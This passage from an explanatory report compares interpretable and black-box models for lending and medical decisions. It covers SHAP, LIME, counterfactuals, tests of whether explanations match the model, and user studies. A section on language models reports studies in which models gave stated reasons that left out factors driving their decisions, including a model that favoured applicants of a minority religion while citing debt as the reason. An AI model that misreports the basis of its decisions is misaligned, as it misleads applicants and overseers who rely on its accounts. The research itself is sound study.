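Rudin's argument is strongest for tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. A short list of pixels from a chest scan would explain nothing, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. She accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language, and attributes this to there being little noise to limit what a complex model can learn. A picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair.

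She doesn't accept that such models have to be black boxes. She and her colleagues built networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, for example, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and adds up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, though harder to train. But they are only partly readable. A doctor could see which parts of a scan the network had matched, but nobody could follow how it calculated their similarity.

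Another objection is that a model of a readable type can still be unreadable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces common additive models learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bump shape and came close to the accuracy of the irregular versions on six datasets. *Interpretability-by-Design* avoids surfaces by giving an input several curves, such as one for working days and one for days off. Across 24 datasets, this method never did worse than an additive model without pairs, and it matched or beat one with pairs on more than half.

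Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms can learn additive models that are equally accurate but contradict each other. Two lenders with the same data could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and each refusal letter would describe that lender's model correctly. They also found that models with very few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, so the model with the fewest inputs isn't always the best choice.

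These objections narrow Rudin's conclusion but don't overturn it for lending, hiring or benefits, where most of the data are in tables. They do mean that someone has to look at an additive model's curves rather than rely on the word "additive" on a specification sheet.

### What the benchmarks find

Older comparisons gave mixed results. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* summarises a 2015 study of 41 methods, which found that combining many models raised AUC by 3 to 5 points on credit data. *GAM(L)A* (2022), however, reported that its additive models did not differ significantly from two leading tree-based methods.

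Recent benchmarks are larger, but few answer the question directly. Billa and colleagues tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines performed best, but their lead was small on the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, where most of the other methods had no stable ranking. The study included no black boxes, so it can help a team choose among readable models but can't show how much performance is lost by using one.

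*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds, comparing 16 methods on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053. Boosted trees remained strong, neural networks caught up when given enough computing time, and tabular foundation models did best on small datasets. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge collection of tables, many of them artificial. Given past cases and new ones, it predicts the new outcomes without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a newer model of this kind, describes further gains on the same 51 datasets. However, the main TabArena ranking records how often one method beats another, so a method can rank high by winning often, even by tiny margins.

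For lending, the most useful figures come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The table gives the averages for four of the methods.

| Method | Type | AUC | Accuracy | Right decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 0.764 | 72.7% | 7,271 |
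| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 71.3% | 7,131 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.725 | 63.4% | 6,343 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable model | 0.715 | 66.7% | 6,665 |

TabPFN-3, the best black box, had a higher AUC than logistic regression, the traditional readable model, on all 14 datasets. Its lead over CatBoost was much smaller, and a statistical test gave a 43 percent probability that the two were practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 AUC.

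The figures in the accuracy column depend on the threshold as well as the model. Baesens and colleagues set each threshold to find defaulters without too many false alarms, rather than to get the most decisions right. XGBoost ranked applicants better than logistic regression did but made more wrong decisions at its threshold.

Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, and their logistic regression may be a weak stand-in for one because it used only straight-line effects. An additive model can also fit curves and interactions between pairs of inputs. A good one would probably close some of the gap, but the benchmark does not show how much. Earlier work suggests the remaining gap would be small. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison of additive models that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*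 (2025) notes that additive models built from neural networks often lag behind XGBoost, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on combinations of many inputs.

Besides ranking borrowers well, it also matters that a model predicts the overall default rate accurately. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 142 defaults per 10,000 borrowers. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. A lender must detect such a bias before it can correct it with a separate adjustment.

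### What a gap means for the lending example

In the lending example, each percentage point of accuracy lost means 100 more wrong decisions among the 10,000 applicants. Suppose the lender's model is a black box and the accuracy gaps from the credit benchmark also apply to this lender. Replacing it with a readable model that is 1.4 points less accurate, the gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost, would add 140 wrong decisions to the existing 1,550. A loss of about 4.7 points, the gap between CatBoost and logistic regression, would add 466.

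The threshold determines who would bear these errors. If all 140 were refusals of people who would have repaid, wrongful refusals would rise from 920 to 1,060, or by 15 percent. A team that values explanations should still treat that increase as serious. But black boxes can harm applicants too. If one in ten of the 2,490 refusal letters gave a false reason, 249 people would be misled about why they had been refused, and some might spend months fixing the wrong problem.

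Before deciding, the lender should measure the accuracy gap between the models on enough of its own data to distinguish a real difference from chance. If two models classify 10 percent of applicants differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.10 / n), where n is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases that is one percentage point, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 cases the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

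### When each choice makes sense

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one if necessary, and measuring how much each step improves performance. This is a sensible default for regulated decisions about individuals. An interpretable model is the better choice when the input columns have clear meanings, the outcomes are noisy and the organisation owes people reasons for its decisions. The team should decide in advance how large a performance gap it will accept between the interpretable model and a more complex one, as it does with its other pass marks.

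A black box is easier to justify when the data are images, sound or free text, or when a fair test shows that it performs much better than a readable model and the readable model's extra errors would do serious harm. It is also easier to justify when someone can check the output without understanding the model. For example, a radiologist can look at the spot that a system has marked on a scan.

Tabular foundation models appeal most to lenders with few past cases. With 750 records, TabPFN-3 reached an AUC of 0.700, against 0.673 for logistic regression. However, its predictions depend partly on tables the lender has never seen, and a new version from the supplier may change decisions even if the lender's data stays the same. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some orderly structure inside these models but reports that understanding of how they compute predictions is very limited.

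A team can also use a black box to improve a readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include. The black box plays no part in live decisions, so nobody has to explain it to an applicant.

### Signs of a wrong choice

With an additive model, the clearest warning is a curve that contradicts what experts know. Suppose the curve for missed payments rises after the fifth, so a sixth improves an applicant's score. Perhaps the lender used to approve such people only after a careful interview, and the few it approved were unusually reliable. A monotonic constraint would remove the rise, but the model might reproduce the same pattern through a related input. The team should therefore investigate the data before applying the constraint.

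Another warning is that the curves change shape whenever the team retrains the model on a slightly different sample. A third is that the model has so many pairwise terms that staff can no longer say how a higher income affects the score. If errors are concentrated in one group of applicants, the model may lack a combination of inputs that matters for that group. Clean curves do not rule this out, since Smart Check was also an additive model.

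The clearest sign that a black box is the wrong choice is that an interpretable model does equally well on the same test. Other warning signs are that two nearly identical applicants get conflicting reasons, or that the model relies on something irrelevant. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the image, which described the X-ray machine and not the patient.

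## Producing explanations and checking that they match the model

If the lender keeps a black-box model, it needs a post-hoc method to estimate the reasons for each refusal. The main methods divide the score among the inputs, imitate the model with a simpler one, map which parts of an image affect the output, or search for a change that would reverse the decision. These methods produce different kinds of answer, so a team needs to know what a result means before putting it in a refusal letter.

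### Dividing the score with Shapley values

A Shapley value is an input's share of the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

SHAP compares the model's score with and without each input. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records, called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. Because an input's effect can depend on which other inputs are already in place, the formula averages over every combination:

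φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the average score when the model gets the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and background values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

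Suppose a model uses only debt and payment history, and gives a refused applicant a score of 0.30. The average score of all applicants is 0.70. Setting only debt to this applicant's value for everyone changes the average to 0.50, and setting only payment history changes it to 0.60.

Adding debt first lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50, a change of −0.20. Adding debt after history lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30, a change of −0.30. Debt's contribution is the average of the two, −0.25. The same steps for history give −0.10 and −0.20, so its contribution is −0.15. The two contributions add up to −0.40, the total change from 0.70 to 0.30.

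The lender could instead fill the gaps with records of approved applicants. Neither the model nor the applicant changes, but the contributions do.

| | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: approved applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score with neither input known | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| With debt alone | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| With history alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| With both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Contribution of debt | −0.25 | −0.20 |
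| Contribution of history | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Total | −0.40 | −0.55 |

The main reason for refusal is now payment history instead of debt. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why the applicant scored below the average applicant and the other why they scored below people who got a loan.

### What the baseline means for a notice of reasons

US law leaves this choice largely to the lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts a comparison with all applicants, a comparison with those at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender that compares with all approved applicants, as in the table, would have to show that its results are substantially similar.

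If the model had two inputs, the letter would probably list both, and the choice of baseline would affect only their order. But the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so with 20 inputs the baseline can determine which reasons the letter includes.

Even the narrower comparison can give different answers, depending on how the comparison group is chosen. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared refused applicants with people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the refused applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent, so in this simulation the choice of comparison group mattered much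 more than the model's errors.

In the most pronounced case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. The randomly chosen group also averaged 53 percent, so late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late but averaged only 27 percent, so credit use was the leading reason.

For a refusal letter, applicants who narrowly passed are usually a better baseline than all applicants, because the letter has to explain why the person fell short. In a model of German credit data in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), the average score was 0.70 and the cut-off was 0.74. With all applicants as the baseline, the contributions for the 189 applicants between those scores would add up to zero or more, although a lender using that cut-off would refuse them all. As with its pass marks, the lender should choose one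 baseline in advance, record it, and use it for every applicant.

### The cost of calculating Shapley values

An exact SHAP calculation for a model with 20 inputs covers 524,288 (2^19) sets of the other inputs for each input, so SHAP software often uses a sample of those sets. Sampling can still be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit decisions once.

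Grouping related inputs can make an exact calculation practical. Sudjianto and Burakov put credit limit, balance and share of credit used into one group because the limit and balance determine the share, so replacing only one of the three would have created an impossible record. With six groups, comparing an applicant with one other person takes 64 runs of the model. Comparing each of the lender's 2,490 refused applicants with 50 people would take about eight million runs, which is feasible for a fast model. But the lender can't tell from the whole group's contribution whether to write "high balance" or "low limit" in the letter.

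### Imitating the model near one applicant

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a small readable model that imitates the black box for cases similar to one applicant. It works in three steps:

1. It creates many artificial applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data, and runs the black box on each.
2. It gives more weight to artificial applicants who are closer to the real one.
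3. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, by making this total as small as possible: Σ closeness × (black-box score − simple model's score)².

For an applicant with a debt share of 45 percent and two missed payments, the result might be:

score ≈ 0.30 − 0.012 × (debt share − 45) − 0.06 × (missed payments − 2)

Each extra percentage point of debt lowers the score by about 0.012. By this formula, cutting the debt share to 20 percent would raise the score to 0.60, but the lender shouldn't promise that. The formula was fitted to match the black box only near a debt share of 45 percent, and the black box's scores may not follow the same straight line farther from that point.

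The user also has to decide how quickly the weight falls with distance, which determines how wide an area the explanation covers. A straight line may fit badly if the area is too wide, while small irregularities in the model can dominate if it is too narrow. A poor fit between the two sets of scores suggests that the team shouldn't use the explanation.

LIME's numbers measure how sensitive the model's output is to each input feature, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 24 said that the values from different methods were not directly comparable.

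### Mapping what matters in an image

For a medical scan, a gradient-based method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It shows the results as a heat map, often called a saliency map. The method needs access to the network's internals, but it is quick because the software that trains networks already calculates gradients.

The plain gradient can miss important evidence. If a network is already almost certain that a scan shows a tumour, brightening one tumour pixel barely changes the score, so the map may be blank where the evidence is strongest. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by moving in small steps from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real scan:

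contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for pixel i along the way

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the scan and x′ᵢ is its brightness in the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores. The baseline again affects the result. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the scan gets a contribution of zero, even if a dark area revealed the disease.

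SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps from several noisy copies of an image to remove speckle. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to highlight whole regions instead of single pixels.

None of these maps shows what the network detected in the highlighted area. A radiologist can't tell from the map alone whether a bright patch at the edge of a chest X-ray comes from diseased tissue or from a printed label, like the word "portable" in Rudin's example.

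### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been 28 percent of your income instead of 45". The software searches for a changed application, x′, that is as close as possible to the real one, x:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ threshold

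The lender has to decide how to measure distance, for instance whether €1,000 more income is a larger change than one fewer missed payment. It also has to rule out impossible changes. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples of such rules for lending: age can't change in response to a refusal, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history also means an older applicant.

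Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. The check should cover a range of values. In an invented example from Cheon and colleagues, a model refuses an applicant with three loans or one, but approves the same applicant with two or none. If the applicant with three loans were told to "have fewer loans" and paid off two, they would still be refused. A monotonic constraint on the number of loans would prevent this.

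A list of the most important inputs doesn't necessarily help a rejected applicant get approved. Cheon and colleagues examined a refusal by a boosted-tree model trained on a public credit dataset. SHAP's top four inputs included age and the share of credit used, but changing any one of the four alone was either impossible or would not have led to approval. Changing either monthly income or the number of credit lines could have. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by the share of possible changes that would lead to approval. In their loan example, two of the three possible changes to the number of loans would lead to approval, while the only possible change to the guarantor input, adding one, would also do so, so the guarantor ranks higher.

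A letter based only on that share could omit the real reason. If the applicant's age lowered the score most, the applicant and the regulator need to know, even though nobody can change their age. US rules also forbid leaving out a principal reason. A lender can meet both needs by listing the main reasons and giving a tested counterfactual separately.

### Checking explanations by deleting inputs

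In a deletion test, the team replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the score should change more than when the team replaces the same number of inputs at random.

This test can reveal a faulty calculation, but it can't determine which baseline to use, because running it already requires one. In the worked example, the applicant's score is 0.30. With all applicants as the baseline, replacing the debt raises the score to 0.60 and replacing the history raises it to 0.50, so the test confirms debt as the main reason. With approved applicants as the baseline, replacing the debt raises it to 0.55 and replacing the history raises it to 0.70, so the test confirms history instead.

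Replacement can also create unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model never learned from such cases, so its scores for them may be unreliable. Krishna and colleagues describe a variant called "remove and retrain", in which the team retrains the model without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest. If accuracy barely falls, those inputs may have mattered less than their ranking implied. But a correlated input may have replaced them, and the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant. The test also requires access to the model and its training data, which a bank that buys its scores may not have.

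Teams can check an explanation method with less effort by running it on a model whose true feature contributions they already know. A simple additive model is suitable because staff can read each contribution from its curves. If the method gets these wrong, it is either faulty or measuring something other than those contributions. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a black-box model with many interactions.

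### Randomising the model's weights

A team can test an explanation method by replacing the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. This makes the network's predictions worthless, so a faithful explanation should change completely. If a heat map still outlines the lungs in a chest X-ray, the method is mostly tracing edges in the image and would draw much the same map for any network. A radiologist could easily find such a map convincing because it looks anatomically sensible.

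The team can randomise the model's weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and measure how similar the explanation map remains to the original. Tree models have no such weights, so the team can retrain them on shuffled outcomes instead. An explanation method that passes these tests responds to the model, but its explanations may still be wrong.

### Testing whether explanations are stable

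A tiny change in the application, such as one euro more income, should not normally change the list of reasons. The team should compare the scores as well as the explanations. If the score also jumps, the fault may be in the model, and a faithful explanation should show it.

An explanation can also change when the application stays the same. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same neural network and the same people, with a new random sample of 100 background records each time. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. At that rate, recalculating the explanations in the lender's test sample of 149 letters would change the leading reason in about 64.

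The result depended strongly on the dataset. The input that ranked first overall also ranked first in 70.2 percent of individual runs on the large credit dataset, compared with about 96 to 97 percent on two much smaller datasets, one on German borrowers and one on diabetes.

Whether explanations look stable depends on how a team measures stability. The sizes of the contributions barely changed between runs, but when several inputs contribute almost equally, a tiny change can reorder them. A refusal letter lists reasons in ranked order, so the lender should test whether the ranking is stable. Even when the model was highly confident in a prediction, the reasons could change between runs.

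Fixing the random seed, so that the software draws the same sample every time, makes the letter repeatable but only hides the problem. Condensing the background data into a few typical records also made repeated runs agree, but on the large credit dataset, 78 to 90 percent of the resulting top-three lists differed substantially from those based on the full training data. Using a larger background sample is a better first step, though it takes longer. If two reasons still swap places, the lender can treat them as equally important and include both.

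### When explanation methods disagree

Users commonly apply several explanation methods and often get conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If two methods each list four top inputs and share three, their agreement is 0.75. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same direction of effect.

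On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored larger patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no relationship on single pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

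Data scientists had no reliable way to settle these conflicts. In a separate survey, 86 percent of responses either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that the respondent did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This might reduce confusion among staff, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations match the model. Two methods can agree because they make similar calculations and share a weakness. They can also disagree without either being wrong, since they may use different baselines or measure different things. The team should therefore choose a method that answers the question in the letter, test it directly, and treat disagreement as a reason to investigate.

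An organisation can also deliberately craft explanations that mislead an auditor.

### When a language model explains its own decision

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give reasons for a decision in fluent prose. Many also write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text written before the answer. This text is another output of the model and may not match the process that led to the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that had no influence.

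One way to detect omissions in a model's explanation is to plant a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as an answer suggested by the user. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. The models did so between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought, but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are normally all a customer would see.

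These rates are approximate, as Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning. Its experiments used fairly small models. The objection matters for researchers who read chains of thought to monitor a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help a lender that has to give its principal reasons, because the lender is at fault if it leaves one out.

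In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which are closer to regulated work. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for factors that changed decisions but rarely appeared in the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants. When religion changed the decision, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited it. In one pair, the refusal described the applicant's debt as too high, while the approval described the same debt as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

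Across 10,000 applications, 3.7 percentage points would be 370 decisions. No reader could have found the pattern from a single letter, because debt is a plausible reason for refusing a loan. The edited applications may have differed in unintended ways, although the researchers removed 42 percent of the candidate factors to reduce this risk.

There is also evidence in favour of such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answer to a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

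gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

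However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. The rate was about 7 percent for the most advanced models. At that rate, about 174 of the lender's 2,490 refusal letters would contain such an explanation. Explanations that improve predictions on average can help developers study a model, but each applicant needs the reasons in their own letter to be right.

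### When a language model explains a decision made by rules

An organisation can instead let fixed rules or a scoring model decide, and use a language model only to write the letter explaining the decision. The letter can still mislead by being incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family's assets exceed the limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact makes it ineligible, but the explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

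Arunkumar tested 20 models on seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision, so it had to cite at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for refusal. When several reasons applied, explanations that cited only one correct reason almost never passed in six of the seven rule sets.

When a refusal had several reasons, the most advanced models' explanations passed 92 to 99 percent of the time, and the smaller open models' explanations passed 23 to 70 percent of the time. The advanced models' average fell to 84 percent when there were four or more independent reasons. Even so, the test was lenient, because an explanation could pass without saying which change would work. When three of the smaller models had to tell people what to change, following their advice exactly led to approval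 in only 17 to 21 percent of cases.

Using another language model to check whether the reasons were true helped little, because it approved nearly every explanation. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work was much more effective. Calculating every reason from the rules and giving the full list to the model that wrote the explanation was also much more effective. With that list, the three smaller models passed in 95 percent of cases on average.

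### Using a language model's text as the official reason

A language model's own account of its decision is not enough evidence for a legal notice of reasons. The CFPB requires the reasons to relate to the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and to describe them accurately. The Court of Justice has a similar requirement. A fluent explanation that cites debt fails both requirements if the decision was based on something else.

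It is safer to calculate the reasons from the model or rules that made the decision, and use the language model only to put them into plain words. Software can then compare each letter with the calculated list and hold back any that adds or omits a reason. This is less flexible, but it gives the lender a record it can show to a court.

If the language model makes the decision itself, the team has to test the model's stated reasons against its behavior. The team can change one fact in an application, run the model several times on each version, and see whether the decision changes. This takes many runs and can only detect factors that somebody thought to test. If the applicant's religion changes the decision, mentioning it in the letter to the applicant would make the explanation more accurate, but the lender would still have to stop using the model for that decision.

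## Testing whether explanations help the people who get them

A refusal letter can give exactly the reasons the model used and still leave the applicant unable to see that one of them is based on a mistake. Fidelity tests can't detect this because they compare the explanation only with the model, so the team also has to give the explanation to people and measure what they do with it.

The right test depends on the reader:

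- Overseers have to tell right outputs from wrong ones, so the test gives them a mixture and counts how often they accept each.
- Affected persons have to understand a decision, contest it if it is wrong, or change what led to it. The test plants mistakes in some decisions and records who challenges them and why.
- Auditors and developers have to find defects in the model itself, so they need a test with models whose defects are already known.

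### Why more agreement is not enough

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight should aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). By that standard, an explanation helps an overseer only if it reduces the number of errors that get through. Many explanations make people agree with the system more often, which does not necessarily reduce errors.

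Suppose loan officers judge the 200 test files from the lending example. The invented figures below show what might happen when the lender adds an explanation.

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors corrected (of 50) | 30 | 20 |
| Right outputs overturned (of 150) | 15 | 6 |
| Agreement with the system (of 200) | 155 | 174 |
| Right final decisions (of 200) | 165 | 164 |

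Overall accuracy is almost the same, but the officers now miss 30 errors instead of 20. Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller (2026) used in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence a person wants before acting:

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of errors the officers correct and F is the share of right outputs they overturn. Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity falls only slightly, from 1.53 to 1.50, while the threshold rises from 0.51 to 1.00. The explanation has made the officers more reluctant to overrule the system but no better at recognising its errors.

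### Doctors shown heat maps from biased models

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician read nine case descriptions with chest X-rays. In six cases they also saw an AI model's estimate. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, got a heat map of the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

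Some of the models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Anyone who understood the map could see that the model was relying on features outside the lungs.

In results reported by The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The maps recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and Jabbour concluded that they had seemingly no effect on overreliance. The clinicians were answering a web survey, not treating real patients, so they may have been less careful than usual.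 But the researchers had made the faulty maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

Heat maps may also add little when the model is sound. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The increase with the map was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

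### Explanations written by language models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether fluent written explanations help people make decisions. They recruited 320 people online, who read a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person earned more than a certain income or, if the person was a student, would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also read an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

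The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, and in a further analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The most persuasive text also slowed people down. The timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared on screen, so the full delay was longer than the measured one.

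A trial with radiologists had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others got a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses produced no significant gain over working without AI.

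Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4 percent of the time if they had read the reasoning and 25.0 to 30.6 percent of the time if they had received little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not clearly help them reject errors. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 percent of cases, against 75). The advantage of the reasoning format remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

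The list of five diagnoses had a clearer drawback. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion in 63 to 80 percent of cases, possibly because a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

Some explanations seem to help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing correct overrides. The effect was small, and its confidence interval extended down to no effect.

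The results may be mixed partly because some explanations take more work to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A loan officer can quickly check "two missed payments" against the credit file, but that explanation doesn't help with the much harder question of whether two missed payments should outweigh a steady job.

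### Consumers judging credit decisions

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a large experiment on the other side of the decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in five cases. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

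- The algorithm had a debt collection account on record that did not exist.
- The algorithm relied on one past debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants got one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants. Another listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of their effects. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the results for the data list and, for each of the other explanations, the difference from those results in percentage points.

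| | Data list | Inputs used | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who saw how the algorithm worked were 16 to 18 points more likely to name its most important input, but they were worse at noticing that its logic was poor. Belton and colleagues suggest that people given a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense.

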